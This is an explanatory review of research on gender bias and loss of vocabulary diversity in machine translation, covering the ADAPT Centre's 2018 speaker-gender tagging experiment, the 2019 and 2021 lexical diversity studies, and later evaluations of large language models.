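# Gender bias and loss of linguistic richness in machine translation: the ADAPT Centre research and its reception

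## The research group and how translation systems choose words

Machine translation (MT) is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Languages differ in what they require a speaker to state, which causes problems for MT systems even with very short sentences. The English "I am happy" becomes *je suis heureux* in French if the speaker is a man and *je suis heureuse* if the speaker is a woman, but the English doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. A human translator works it out from context. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) pointed out in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* that most MT systems lacked this context because they translated each sentence in isolation, so they used whichever form was statistically more likely.

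The more likely form tended to be masculine. In *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove (2020) describes running a list of 111 French reflexive verbs, which often mark gender, through Google Translate in May 2019. None came out with a feminine ending, but Google Translate rendered "I was raped" with the feminine *violée*.

Between 2018 and 2021, Eva Vanmassenhove and a changing set of co-authors published three studies of this tendency. In all three, they argue that MT systems favour frequent forms at the expense of rare ones, and that this reduces the linguistic richness of translations and makes gender bias worse.

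### The people and their institutions

Vanmassenhove did her doctorate under Andy Way in the School of Computing at Dublin City University and signed the thesis in September 2019. Both worked in ADAPT, a publicly funded research centre for digital content technology that spans several Irish universities, including Trinity College Dublin. Her funding came from a university scholarship and Science Foundation Ireland, then a state agency that funded science and engineering research.

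Vanmassenhove did much of the work for the gender study during a month at Uppsala University in Sweden with Christian Hardmeier, an MT researcher there. Hardmeier, Way and Vanmassenhove first presented the paper at a conference in Brussels in 2018.

The next study, *Lost in Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way, 2019), is on vocabulary. It is the only one of the studies that came entirely from Dublin, as all three researchers gave ADAPT at Dublin City University as their address. By the time of the last study, *Machine Translationese* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam, 2021), Vanmassenhove and Dimitar Shterionov had moved to Tilburg University in the Netherlands. They wrote it with Matthew Gwilliam of the University of Maryland, without Way. *Machine Translationese* extends the 2019 paper's measurements and reuses its corpus and languages, but strictly speaking it is not ADAPT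 research.

### Grammatical gender

Linguists use the word "gender" for more than one thing, including the natural gender of a person or animal and the grammatical gender of a noun. Grammatical gender is largely arbitrary. In French, the word for monkey (*le singe*) is masculine and the word for banana (*la banane*) is feminine. Grammatical gender can also conflict with natural gender. Vanmassenhove quotes Mark Twain's word-for-word English rendering of a German text, in which a fishwife is "it" and one of her fish scales is "she".

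French adjectives and many participles take an ending that agrees with the noun or person they describe. English has kept only remnants of gender, such as "he" and "she" or "actress", so anyone translating from English into French must often add a gender that the original lacks.

Sometimes the original sentence marks the speaker's gender, but the system loses it in translation. In May 2019 Google Translate turned a Bulgarian "I am happy", with a feminine adjective, into French with a masculine one. Vanmassenhove guessed that the system had translated through English, whose adjectives don't mark gender.

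### From paired sentences to a likely word

An MT system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. All three studies used Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, which supplied well over a million sentence pairs for English and French. The training program extracts statistics from the pairs, without anyone writing a rule for a word like *heureuse*. The finished system then searches for a highly probable translation of each new sentence.

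Phrase-based statistical MT, the dominant method until about 2016, assembles a translation from short runs of words counted in translated texts. In its textbook form, which Vanmassenhove sets out, the system looks for the translation *t* of a source sentence *s* that maximises

P(*s* | *t*) × P(*t*).

The first factor, the translation model, is the probability of the source sentence given the candidate translation. The second, the language model P(*t*), measures how common the candidate is in French. *Je suis heureux* and *je suis heureuse* both translate back into English as "I am happy", so the translation model gives that sentence nearly the same probability for each. The choice therefore depends on P(*t*), which reflects how often each version appears in the French data.

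Neural MT does the job with a neural network. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into lists of numbers. The other half, the decoder, produces the translation one word at a time. At each step it gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the source sentence and on the words already produced:

P(*t* | *s*) = P(*t*₁ | *s*) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁, *s*) × P(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂, *s*) × …

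In practice, as Vanmassenhove and colleagues put it in the 2019 study, translating comes down to finding the likeliest word at each step.

The studies used two kinds of network. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a sentence word by word and maintains a memory, with gates that control what it keeps, adds and passes on. A Transformer relates all the words of a sentence to one another directly instead of reading them one by one, which makes it faster to train. Both have a fixed vocabulary, typically of 30,000 to 50,000 entries. Developers usually fill it with subword units, pieces that the system can combine into words not on the list. An algorithm finds these pieces by counting letter sequences, without using grammatical rules. In one of Vanmassenhove's systems, "stormtroopers" was split into *stor*, *m*, *tro*, *op* and *ers*.

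A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is a general text generator that can also translate on request. Vanmassenhove (2024) explains in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* how these GPT-type models differ from conventional neural MT systems. Both are Transformers, but GPT-type models have only the decoder half, have many more parameters, and learn mainly from monolingual text, whereas MT systems learn from carefully curated translation pairs.

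These systems do not distinguish between choices of style and choices of grammar, and the group's whole argument depends on this. Vanmassenhove and colleagues compare two English words. A translator can render "uncountable" as *innombrable*, *incalculable* or *indénombrable* according to taste, but the choice between *intelligent* and *intelligente* for "smart" has to follow grammatical gender. The system treats both as one source word with several competing outputs, and when the context gives little guidance, it chooses between them by probability. If that process displaces rare synonyms, it should displace rare endings as well.

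Losing an inflected form is more serious than losing varied vocabulary, because it can leave a system unable to produce the correct sentence at all. Consistent vocabulary can even be welcome in a technical manual, as Vanmassenhove and colleagues more or less concede in the 2021 study.

### Why BLEU barely notices

Researchers usually judge MT quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the wording of a machine translation matches a human reference translation. The scoring program calculates what proportion of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the reference. It combines the four proportions into one score and lowers it if the output is too short.

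Suppose a test set has 2,000 sentences of 20 words each, and a system reproduces the reference perfectly except in 40 sentences, where it describes a woman with the masculine *heureux* in mid-sentence instead of the feminine *heureuse*. Each error affects one single word, two word pairs, three triples and four sequences of four words. Together, the 40 errors lower the BLEU score from 100 to about 99.7.

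A harmless synonym in the same position would lower the score by exactly as much, since BLEU does not weight errors by how serious they are. Vanmassenhove does see an advantage in counting only exact matches, because this registers the difference between *heureux* and *heureuse*, which a measure that also gives credit for a shared stem may miss. But BLEU also registers so many other differences that a change in the score cannot be read as a change in gender accuracy. Europarl makes this worse, because parliamentary speech is formal and, as Vanmassenhove and colleagues noted in the gender study, contains few sentences in which speakers say "I".

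### Data bias and algorithmic bias

Part of the masculine default comes from data bias, an imbalance in the training texts. Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that men had spoken 67.39% of the sentences in their English–French portion of Europarl. Men were the majority in every age group except the youngest, speakers aged 20 to 30, who accounted for 0.71% of all sentences.

Bias can come from stereotypes in the texts as well as from unequal numbers of men and women. In her 2024 chapter, Vanmassenhove calls the imbalance in numbers coverage bias and the stereotypes social bias. Some of her Google Translate examples from 2019 suggest social bias. "I am beautiful" and "I am a surgeon" both came out masculine in Spanish, but "I am a beautiful surgeon" came out feminine. She warns against reading too much into single cases like these, since a comma or a full stop could also change the gender.

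The 2019 and 2021 studies use "algorithmic bias" to mean a system's own tendency to make frequent forms more frequent, and rare forms rarer, than they were in its training data.

Another invented example separates data bias from algorithmic bias. Suppose that in the training texts "happy" corresponds to *heureux* 70% of the time and to *heureuse* 30% of the time, and that the context never shows which is right. That split is the data bias. A system can learn it perfectly, assigning probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and still output *heureux* 100% of the time because it always picks the likelier form. The increase from 70% to 100% is the algorithmic bias. If the system instead chose each word at random according to those probabilities, its output would keep the 70/30 split.

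Sampling is less accurate than always choosing the more common form. Always answering *heureux* is right 70 times in 100, while sampling is right only 58 times (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so a developer who cares about accuracy will end up with the masculine every time. Sampling also does little for the individual speaker, since it gets the overall proportions right but the gender wrong for 42 people in 100. Knowing who is speaking would help, which is the idea behind the 2018 experiment with gender tags. In real text the context often helps, so one would expect the masculine to be amplified somewhat but not to replace the feminine entirely. Only measurement can show how large the effect is.

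Researchers studied how trained models might amplify bias in image labelling before they studied it in translation. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the people and objects involved. In the training photographs of cooking, the cook was a woman in about 66% of cases and a man in 33%, a skew of 33 percentage points towards women. When the trained model labelled new photographs, it labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of cases and a man in 16%, which widened the skew to 68 points.

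Cooking was one of the activities with larger amplification. The average across all the verbs in the collection was about 5 percentage points, rising to about 7 for verbs that were already strongly skewed, and fewer than half of the verbs showed any amplification. Still, the model relied on the statistics even though a photograph usually shows whether the cook is a man or a woman, a clue that "I am happy" doesn't give about its speaker. Zhao and colleagues also cut the average amplification on this task by 40.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy, by forcing the model's gender ratios to stay close to those of the training set.

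The evidence for translation was thinner. Prates and colleagues had used Google Translate to translate sentences about occupations into English from 12 languages with gender-neutral pronouns, and found that women appeared less often in the output than in US employment statistics. This suggests amplification but doesn't establish it because, as Vanmassenhove observed, the comparison was with the labour market and not with the texts the system had learned from. Those texts may well have been more skewed towards men than the labour market, in which case data bias alone could explain the gap. Isolating the algorithm's effect requires comparing a system's output with its own training data.

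Vanmassenhove had reached the same suspicion through grammar. The earlier chapters of her thesis deal with errors that look unrelated, such as verbs in the wrong person or past tenses that misplace an action in time. The systems repeatedly used a common form where a rarer one belonged. Third-person verb forms, for instance, are often more frequent than first- and second-person ones, and the systems got the rarer ones wrong. She came to think that these problems might share a single cause, and that gender errors were another result of it.

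The three studies take up different parts of this idea. In 2018 the researchers gave the system the speaker's gender, which it had lacked, and looked at what changed. In 2019 and 2021 they compared the words and word forms in MT output with those in the training texts, to see whether the frequent ones had become more frequent. The link between the two lines of work was a conjecture from the start. In the 2019 paper, Vanmassenhove and colleagues wrote only that the lack of diversity "might be the underlying cause" of gender-biased output. This is reasonable, since a preference for the most likely word could produce both effects, but a system with a rich vocabulary might still translate every surgeon as a man.

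## Giving the system the speaker's gender: the 2018 study

If a system writes *heureux* because it has no information about the speaker's gender, the obvious thing to try is adding that information. Vanmassenhove and colleagues did this in the gender study and, as far as they knew, were the first to build a neural MT system with information about the speaker. Rabinovich and colleagues had tried something similar with phrase-based MT in 2017. They treated men's and women's speech as separate domains, as a developer might treat legal and medical texts, but their systems did no better than an ordinary one.

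### Labelling the speeches

Europarl's source files name the speaker of each paragraph. Vanmassenhove and colleagues matched these names to records that Rabinovich and colleagues had released on members of the European Parliament. The records gave each member's country, date of birth and gender, although the gender entries were predictions. The researchers published the resulting labelled corpora, which cover 20 language pairs that all include English. They range from 251,833 sentence pairs for English–Hungarian to 1,440,620 for English–French. Men spoke about two-thirds of the sentences in every corpus used in the experiments, since the corpora largely contain the same speeches in different languages.

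Vanmassenhove and colleagues put a gender tag in front of every English sentence, as in "FEMALE Madam President, as a…". The network treats the tag as one more source word. In the training data, FEMALE appears more often alongside French sentences with feminine endings, and the network can learn that connection. Sennrich and colleagues had already used the same method to control how polite a translation was. The drawback is that the user must also supply the tag for every new sentence.

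For each of ten language pairs, the researchers trained two LSTM systems, one with tags and a baseline without. They expected the tags to help with French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Greek, in which adjectives and some verb forms can agree with the speaker's gender. They included Danish, Dutch, Finnish, German and Swedish, which have no such agreement, because men and women might also choose different words.

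### What the scores show

These are the BLEU scores on 2,000 randomly chosen sentences per language. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Translation from English into | Baseline | With tag | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.82 | 39.26 | +1.44* |
| Italian | 31.46 | 31.75 | +0.29* |
| Portuguese | 36.11 | 36.33 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 31.38 | 31.54 | +0.16 |
| Spanish | 42.47 | 42.28 | −0.19 |
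| Danish | 36.69 | 37.00 | +0.31* |
| Dutch | 28.35 | 28.22 | −0.13 |
| German | 28.28 | 28.05 | −0.23 |
| Swedish | 35.42 | 35.19 | −0.23 |
| Finnish | 21.82 | 21.35 | −0.47* |

The results weakly support the researchers' prediction. Translation improved for four of the five languages with speaker agreement and got worse for four of the five without it. The exceptions were Spanish, which has speaker agreement but did not improve, and Danish, which lacks it but did. Only the French gain was large.

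For French, Vanmassenhove and colleagues also tested men's and women's sentences separately, and then sentences containing "I".

| French test set | Baseline | With tag | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 37.58 | 38.71 | +1.13 |
| Women | 37.75 | 38.97 | +1.22 |
| Men, first person | 39.00 | 39.66 | +0.66 |
| Women, first person | 37.32 | 38.57 | +1.25 |

The tag improved translations of women's and men's sentences almost equally. If it had mainly corrected endings, women's sentences should have gained a lot and men's very little, because an untagged system already leans towards the masculine.

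The gains are also too big to come from better agreement alone. In the invented example used earlier to explain BLEU, 40 wrong endings in 2,000 sentences lowered the score by about 0.3 points. At that rate, a gain of 1.22 would require correcting more than 160 endings, or about one in every twelve sentences. The true number would be higher, because in a translation that scores 38, the words around a corrected ending often don't match the reference either, so each correction raises the score less. Parliamentary speeches don't contain that many sentences in which the speaker's gender shows. Vanmassenhove and colleagues also concluded that better agreement could not be the whole explanation.

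The first-person sentences are the best evidence in the scores that the tag corrected some endings, because their gain was 0.59 points larger for women than for men. Some of that difference may be chance. The random French test set gained 1.44 points, more than either the men's or the women's set, although it contains both kinds of sentence. The choice of test sentences alone can therefore probably shift a result by a few tenths of a point.

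The tag corrected the gender in some translations but not in others. When a woman said she was happy, the baseline used the masculine *heureux* and the tagged system used the feminine *heureuse*. Where the baseline called a man *vice-présidente*, the tagged system called him *vice-président*. But when a woman said she was embarrassed, both systems used the masculine *embarrassé*. Vanmassenhove and colleagues didn't report how often the tag corrected an ending or failed to.

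In other sentences the tag changed the vocabulary. The baseline translated one speaker's opening as *J'ai un nombre de commentaires*, and the tagged system translated it as *J'ai plusieurs remarques*, which matches the human reference. Both translations are correct, and neither contains a word that depends on the speaker's gender.

### Personalisation or stereotyping?

Vanmassenhove and colleagues attributed the new vocabulary to differences in how men and women speak. Their main example was the verbs *croire* ("believe") and *penser* ("think"). By frequency in their French data, *crois* ranked 303rd for men and 373rd for women, while *pense* ranked almost the same for both. *Croire* expresses more confidence than *penser*, so they connected the difference with earlier findings that women use less assertive language.

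This evidence is weak because it rests on one pair of verbs, and much of the French in Europarl is a translator's wording, not the speaker's. The researchers pointed out that translation tends to erase an author's personal traits. Men and women in the Parliament may also have tended to speak on different subjects. If so, the gender tag would have made the vocabulary easier to predict even if their styles were identical.

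If the differences are real, one argument for having a translation system act on them is that systems without tags aren't neutral either. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which Hovy and colleagues ran online reviews through commercial MT systems and used classifiers to guess the reviewers' age and gender from the output. The translations made the reviewers sound older and more male. A woman whose reviews are translated this way loses some of her own voice, and restoring it would be a kind of personalisation.

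But the tag records only that the speaker is a woman, and the system then favours the wording that women in the European Parliament tended to use. A woman who says "I believe" with complete conviction could have it translated as *je pense* because other women used *crois* less often. Savoldi and colleagues warn that gender differences in language are far from universal, and that a model built on only two gender categories will reproduce that simplification.

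The charge of stereotyping therefore seems right for vocabulary. The English sentence already contains the speaker's choice between "think" and "believe", and a system can preserve it without knowing the speaker's gender. But French grammar often requires a choice between masculine and feminine endings that the English doesn't settle.

In 2018, Vanmassenhove and her co-authors saw the changes in vocabulary as a reason to consider the speaker's gender even for languages that don't mark it. But in her 2024 chapter, she describes the changes as a potentially undesirable side effect of a method meant to correct agreement.

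### Who the tag leaves out

The tag covers only the speaker, so it can help with "I am happy" but not with "my doctor is happy". Savoldi and colleagues also describe a problem in later work that tagged individual words. When a sentence mentioned several people, a tag meant for one of them could make the system more likely to give the others the same gender.

The method also requires knowing the speaker's gender. The European Parliament keeps records of its members, but a translation website usually has no information about the person typing. Savoldi and colleagues advise against guessing gender from first names, since this makes assumptions about people's identity and can introduce new bias. The tag also had only two values, so it could not represent a non-binary speaker.

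Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019), in *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation*, did something similar without training a new system. They put a phrase such as "She said to them:" before the English sentence, translated both with Google Translate, and removed the phrase from the result. This works because a good system can often link "I" in the sentence to "she" in the phrase. The phrase can also describe the audience, which matters in Hebrew, where the form of "you" depends on the gender and number of the people addressed.

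Moryossef and colleagues tested the method on 1,244 sentences from a stand-up show by the American comedian Sarah Silverman, translated into Hebrew. Adding "She said to them:" raised the BLEU score from 18.67 to 20.97. "I said to them:", which doesn't specify the speaker's gender, raised it to 20.23, and the incorrect "He said to them:" raised it to 19.5. The researchers suspected that the word "said" made the system's style more conversational. So perhaps a third of the improvement came from the speaker's gender, and the BLEU score once again reflected other changes too.

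They also used a grammar-analysis program to count the verb forms that went with "I", which the 2018 study had not done. Google Translate on its own produced far too few feminine verbs. Adding "She said" brought the share much closer to that of the human translation, though still below it, which is direct evidence that the phrase changed the verb endings.

Moryossef and colleagues also tried the phrase on the French test sets from 2018. Google Translate improved by 0.62 points on men's sentences and 0.93 on women's, a less even split than the tag had produced. In a small trial with one example for each of ten languages, the phrase gave the right form for both genders in only six. Whichever gender it specified, the translation was masculine in Portuguese, Russian and Catalan and feminine in Czech. The approach shares the tag's main weakness, which is that the user has to know who is speaking.

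### Reception in fairness research

In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues class the tag as one of several ways to reduce bias by changing how a model is trained. They consider the problem it addresses partly one of unequal service, because a woman who translates her own biography has to spend time correcting masculine forms that a man wouldn't need to change. They see this inequality in the 2018 baseline, which scored 1.68 points lower on women's first-person sentences than on men's. But the two sets contain different sentences, and the women's may just have been harder to translate.

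With the tag, scores fell for Spanish, and the gains for Greek and Portuguese were not statistically significant. The survey therefore overstates the results when it reports consistent gains for languages with grammatical gender.

By 2021 researchers had built tests that check gender directly, which BLEU can't do. The best known, WinoMT, has 3,888 English sentences that mention two people by their occupations and refer to one of them as "he" or "she". A program then checks whether the translation gives that person the right gender.

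Vanmassenhove later co-wrote *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 papers which found that 105 treated gender as binary, as the 2018 study had. Of the 108 papers explicitly about gender bias, 58 discussed the harm it might do to people, and the other 50 treated it as a purely technical or linguistic problem. Only 40 of the 133 used human evaluation. The review places the 2018 study among early work that dealt with gender without calling it bias. That is slightly unfair, since the 2018 study's introduction describes a "male bias" that discriminates against half the population.

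The reviewers' main conclusion is that no single technical fix exists. They found 51 papers proposing remedies, none clearly the best. They reached this conclusion partly because people disagree about what a fair translation would be. When the English doesn't specify gender, one user may want both forms, another may want neutral wording, and a third may want the system to remember their own gender. Storing a user's gender raises privacy questions that tagging a politician's speech did not.

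Offering both forms also has practical limits. Google Translate and DeepL now offer both for simple sentences, but according to the 2025 review, a realistic sentence that mentions several people can have more than ten valid versions.

### Gender in current systems

A user of a large language model can write in the prompt that the speaker is a woman, which serves the same purpose as the gender tag in the 2018 study. The models' default behavior when no gender is given has been slower to change.

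In an early test, now dated, Vanmassenhove had ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, translate 50 English sentences into Italian in mid-2023. Only five of the results gave every valid gender alternative correctly. When she explicitly asked for every alternative, 16 of the 50 were entirely correct. All the missing alternatives were feminine, and some of the extra ones were absurd. For a sentence about "my mother", ChatGPT offered versions about a father, a brother and a sister.

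In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, including Vanmassenhove, measured the masculine default more carefully. They replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they", so that nothing in the sentence gave the person's gender, and had three related models translate the sentences into Italian. Llama 2, a general-purpose model, chose the masculine in 85.3% of the cases where the checking program could detect a gender. TowerBase, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on translation data, chose it in 85.6%. The figure fell to 75.2% for TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase further trained to follow translation instructions.

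They also tested whether the models used a pronoun when the sentence contained one. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she", and gave credit only if the model got the occupation right in both. Llama 2 did this for 13.1% of pairs and TowerInstruct for 36.7%. mBART, an older encoder-decoder model, did slightly better at 38.5%. This is a problem for the idea behind the tag, because in most pairs the models failed to use gender information consistently even though it was in the sentence.

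These are small models built on a 2023 design, so the percentages don't carry over to today's strongest systems. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) provides some evidence on newer systems, covering translation to and from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. When translating occupations from Basque into languages that do mark gender, every system tested used masculine forms more often than feminine ones, and by more than the real make-up of those occupations would explain. The effect was weaker and less systematic in translation into Basque, where the tests included GPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4. This is to be expected, since Basque doesn't force the translator to choose a gender.

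Speech translation systems that work from audio, by comparison, have access to the speaker's voice. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), the better of two types of model got 77–81% of feminine forms right in Spanish, French and Italian, against 91–94% of masculine ones. The weaker type got only 39–50% of feminine forms right. Even so, the weaker type chose a feminine form in 138 of the Spanish examples, and in 116 of those the feminine was the rarer form of the word in the training data, presumably because something in the voice or the sentence outweighed frequency. Relying on the voice is also a problem, as Savoldi and colleagues noted in 2021, because it means sorting people into two genders by how they sound.

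Most of this research still tests sentences one at a time, including 118 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review. Large language models can read whole documents, and an earlier page may well make the speaker's gender clear, so these tests may overstate how often the models get it wrong in ordinary use. The extra context helps only if the models use it, and the models in Manna and colleagues' study often ignored a pronoun in the same sentence.

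## Measuring lost vocabulary: the 2019 and 2021 studies

The 2018 experiment dealt with one missing piece of information, the speaker's gender. In *Lost in Translation* (2019), Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested whether MT systems favour frequent words in general. They repeated the test with better systems and more measures in *Machine Translationese* (2021).

### Translating the training data

For both studies, the researchers trained a phrase-based system, an LSTM and a Transformer on about 1.47 million Europarl sentence pairs for English-French and English-Spanish. They then had each system translate the English sentences from its training data and compared the output with the human-written French or Spanish in the corpus. The 2019 study also covered nearly 500,000 new sentences per language, and the 2021 study added translation into English.

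These studies tested translation systems on their own training data because a system may do better there than on new text. Developers normally avoid such tests for the same reason. New text may contain words that were not in the training data, and the output could be poorer for that reason alone. The training data includes every test sentence together with its translation, so Vanmassenhove and colleagues argued that if words are still lost, only the algorithm can be responsible.

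"The algorithm" covers at least two possible causes, though. The network may learn the wrong probabilities, or it may learn the right ones and lose variety when the system searches for a likely translation. Ott, Auli and colleagues had already separated the two in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). They had a neural system translate 300,000 of its English–French training sentences in two ways. When it drew each word at random according to its probabilities, French words appeared about as often as in the human text, except for extremely rare ones. The other way was beam search, the standard method, which keeps a few of the most likely partial translations at each step. With beam search, the system used common words too often and rarer words too little.

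Ott and colleagues also replaced each of ten words in the training data with one of two alternatives, in fixed proportions, and trained a new system. Random drawing reproduced the proportions, but beam search exaggerated whichever alternative was more common. The experiment closely resembles the invented *heureux* example from earlier, but it used a real system.

Much of the loss therefore probably arises when the system chooses its output. Later research supports this. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) found that beam search handled rare words worse than random sampling did, and *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) found that random sampling produced even more varied grammatical patterns than human translators. The 2019 and 2021 studies measured only finished translations, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from learning and how much from the search.

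Translators produced only part of the human French in Europarl, so the studies don't show that a human translator working from the English would have kept all the variety of the French. Earlier research, which Vanmassenhove and colleagues cite, found that human translations are simpler than original writing. The mix of translated and original French doesn't matter for the question of amplification, because the systems learned from all of it.

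### Three measures of variety

The 2019 study used three standard measures of lexical diversity. The simplest, the type/token ratio, is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, which gives a ratio of 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. For the human-written French, it was 0.0029 in the training data but 0.0057 in the smaller test set, so the ratio is only useful for comparing texts of similar length.

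Yule's I also rises with the number of different words in a text and falls as the text repeats them more. It is less sensitive to length, but it depends roughly on the square of the number of different words, so a system that drops many rare words scores very low.

MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity) depends much less on rare words. A program reads through the text and tracks the type/token ratio of the current stretch. When the ratio drops to a threshold (0.72 in the 2021 study), it starts a new stretch. The score is the average length of the stretches, so at that threshold a score of 124 means that the text runs for about 124 words before 28% of them are repeats.

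These are the 2019 scores for new sentences translated from English into French.

| | Type/token ratio × 1,000 | Yule's I | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human French | 5.70 | 33.67 | 124.2 |
| Phrase-based | 4.80 | 21.12 | 113.9 |
| Transformer | 2.60 | 6.54 | 119.0 |
| LSTM | 2.20 | 4.48 | 106.1 |

The human text scored highest on every measure, as it did for Spanish and for the training sentences. The ranking of the systems depends on the measure. The phrase-based system used many more distinct words, but the Transformer repeated itself less within a passage. The 2019 paper's conclusion that the phrase-based system had the richest vocabulary of the systems on all three measures is wrong for MTLD.

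### Which words disappeared

The human French in the training data contains about 131,100 different word forms. When the Transformer translated the English side of that data, about 87,600 of those forms, or two-thirds, never appeared in its output. About 95,500 were missing from the LSTM's output and about 45,100 from the phrase-based system's.

Almost all the missing words were rare. Vanmassenhove and colleagues classed a word as frequent if it occurred more often than the average word. Only about 6,700 words did, and the Transformer lost three of them.

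In the Transformer's French, 3,839 of the frequent words became more common and 2,901 became less common. For the phrase-based system, the split was almost even, at 3,362 to 3,381. In both systems, though, the increases added up to about 20% more than the decreases, so frequent words became more common as a group.

The effect is easier to see in the translations of a single word. The researchers picked 15 English words at random and looked at how the systems translated them. In the human Spanish, "also" was *también* in 90.6% of cases, *además* in 7.2% and *igualmente* in 2.1%, according to Vanmassenhove's thesis. The Transformer used *también* 97.6% of the time, *además* 2.3% and *igualmente* 0.1%. The most common translation became more frequent and the alternatives became rarer, which is a clear case of algorithmic bias.

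### An unequal comparison

The 2019 study put the neural systems at a disadvantage, which Vanmassenhove and colleagues acknowledged. Such systems normally build words from subword units, but the researchers left these out to count whole words without a splitting algorithm adding variation. The network therefore had to learn each of the 131,100 French words separately, including words that appeared only a few times in the training data.

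The phrase-based system had an unfair advantage because it copies any word it has no translation for, so an English word left in the French output counts as extra vocabulary. In principle it should have a translation for every word in its training data, but Vanmassenhove found copied words there too. When the French-to-English phrase-based system translated its own training text, about 30,000 of the 106,400 different words in its output did not occur in the human English text. Copying inflates the type/token ratio and Yule's I, but has much less effect on the number of missing French words, since a copied English word rarely matches one of them.

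The 2019 study also tested what happens when a system is trained on machine-translated text, which developers often use when human translations are scarce. The researchers machine-translated the French training sentences into English, trained new systems on the resulting pairs, and used those systems to translate the original English into French. If every round of machine translation removed some variety, the new systems should have produced less varied French.

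This was a weak test because only the English side was machine text. The French that the systems learned to write still came from humans. Diversity also did not fall consistently. The new systems scored higher than the old ones in 29 of 36 comparisons across measures, systems, languages and sets of sentences. However, translations of "also" became less varied, with the Transformer's use of *también* rising to 98.1%.

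### The 2021 study

Vanmassenhove and colleagues dealt with both problems in 2021. They gave the neural systems subword units and replaced every word that the phrase-based system couldn't translate with the same marker, so that copied words no longer raised its score. They also increased the number of measures to nine. These are the French results for six of them, all from translations of the training sentences.

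| | Human | Transformer | Phrase-based | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type/token ratio × 1,000 | 3.02 | 2.07 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Yule's I × 10,000 | 9.28 | 3.82 | 3.00 | 2.14 |
| MTLD | 119.4 | 115.7 | 112.0 | 104.9 |
| Share of text outside the 2,000 commonest words | 13.61% | 11.75% | 11.74% | 10.88% |
| Synonym type/token ratio (rescaled) | 15.10 | 12.25 | 11.87 | 10.96 |
| Entropy of word forms × 100 | 75.20 | 73.13 | 69.00 | 69.28 |

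In the 2021 study, the human text scored best on all nine measures, but the Transformer beat the phrase-based system on the three standard ones in both French and Spanish. On the same French training sentences in 2019, the type/token ratio (times 1,000) had been 1.09 for the Transformer and 2.64 for the phrase-based system. By 2021 the Transformer's ratio had nearly doubled, while the phrase-based system's had fallen by a third. The 2019 finding that neural systems lose far more words than phrase-based ones was therefore largely a result of how the researchers had set up the systems.

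Subword units may have slightly inflated the Transformer's type/token ratio, because they let a system assemble words that don't exist, and those words count towards the ratio too.

The fourth row of the table uses a method from research on language learners, who tend to rely on very common words. Words outside the 2,000 commonest took up 13.61% of the human French and 11.75% of the Transformer's. This is a much smaller difference than one might expect from the tens of thousands of word forms that went missing in 2019, because most of those were so rare that a reader would seldom have met them. (The published Spanish figures for the Transformer on this measure are identical to those for its English translations from Spanish, presumably through a copying error.)

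Three further measures concern synonyms. The researchers looked up English nouns, verbs and adjectives in a bilingual dictionary and counted how often each possible translation appeared in the French or Spanish text. For "look", the Transformer's Spanish contained *mirar* 4,002 times and *esperar* 3,302 times, but never *ojeada* or *mirada*. The method apparently counts every *esperar*, which usually means "hope" or "wait", whether or not the English sentence contained "look". It therefore only roughly measures how a system chooses between synonyms.

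The phrase-based system leads the Transformer on all three synonym measures in Spanish, but in French the Transformer leads on the synonym type/token ratio. Vanmassenhove and colleagues' claim that the phrase-based system leads on all three therefore does not hold for French.

They also concluded that MT does more damage to French and Spanish than to English, which has fewer word forms. The standard measures give this conclusion little support, although it would fit the idea that inflected forms are especially at risk. The LSTM's type/token ratio was 48% below that of the human text in both French and English, and the phrase-based system's was about 40% below in both. On MTLD, both systems' English translations fell further behind the human text than their French ones did.

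### Masculine and feminine presidents

The last two measures capture morphological diversity, which is how many different forms of each word appear and how evenly they are used. A program first groups the forms under their lemma, or dictionary form. Vanmassenhove and colleagues illustrate the method with the French word for "president", which has four forms. The feminine share in the last column is calculated from their counts.

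| | *président* | *présidents* | *présidente* | *présidentes* | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 93,774 | 2,029 | 1,490 | 8 | 1.54% |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 1,952 | 617 | 0 | 0.65% |
| Phrase-based | 99,367 | 2,019 | 496 | 1 | 0.49% |
| LSTM | 95,272 | 2,039 | 291 | 0 | 0.30% |

The first measure, Shannon entropy, uses each form's share *p* of the total:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

In the human text the four shares are about 0.9638, 0.0209, 0.0153 and 0.0001, which give an entropy of 0.0356 + 0.0807 + 0.0640 + 0.0008, or about 0.181. The entropy would be 0 if the text used only one form and 1.386 if it used all four equally, so the human French is very uneven. The Transformer's output is more uneven, with an entropy of 0.139.

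The second measure, Simpson's index, is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.9295 for the human text. This is the chance that two randomly picked occurrences of the word have the same form, so a higher value means less diversity. The formula printed in the paper is the reciprocal of this sum and would give 1.076, but the researchers report the sum itself.

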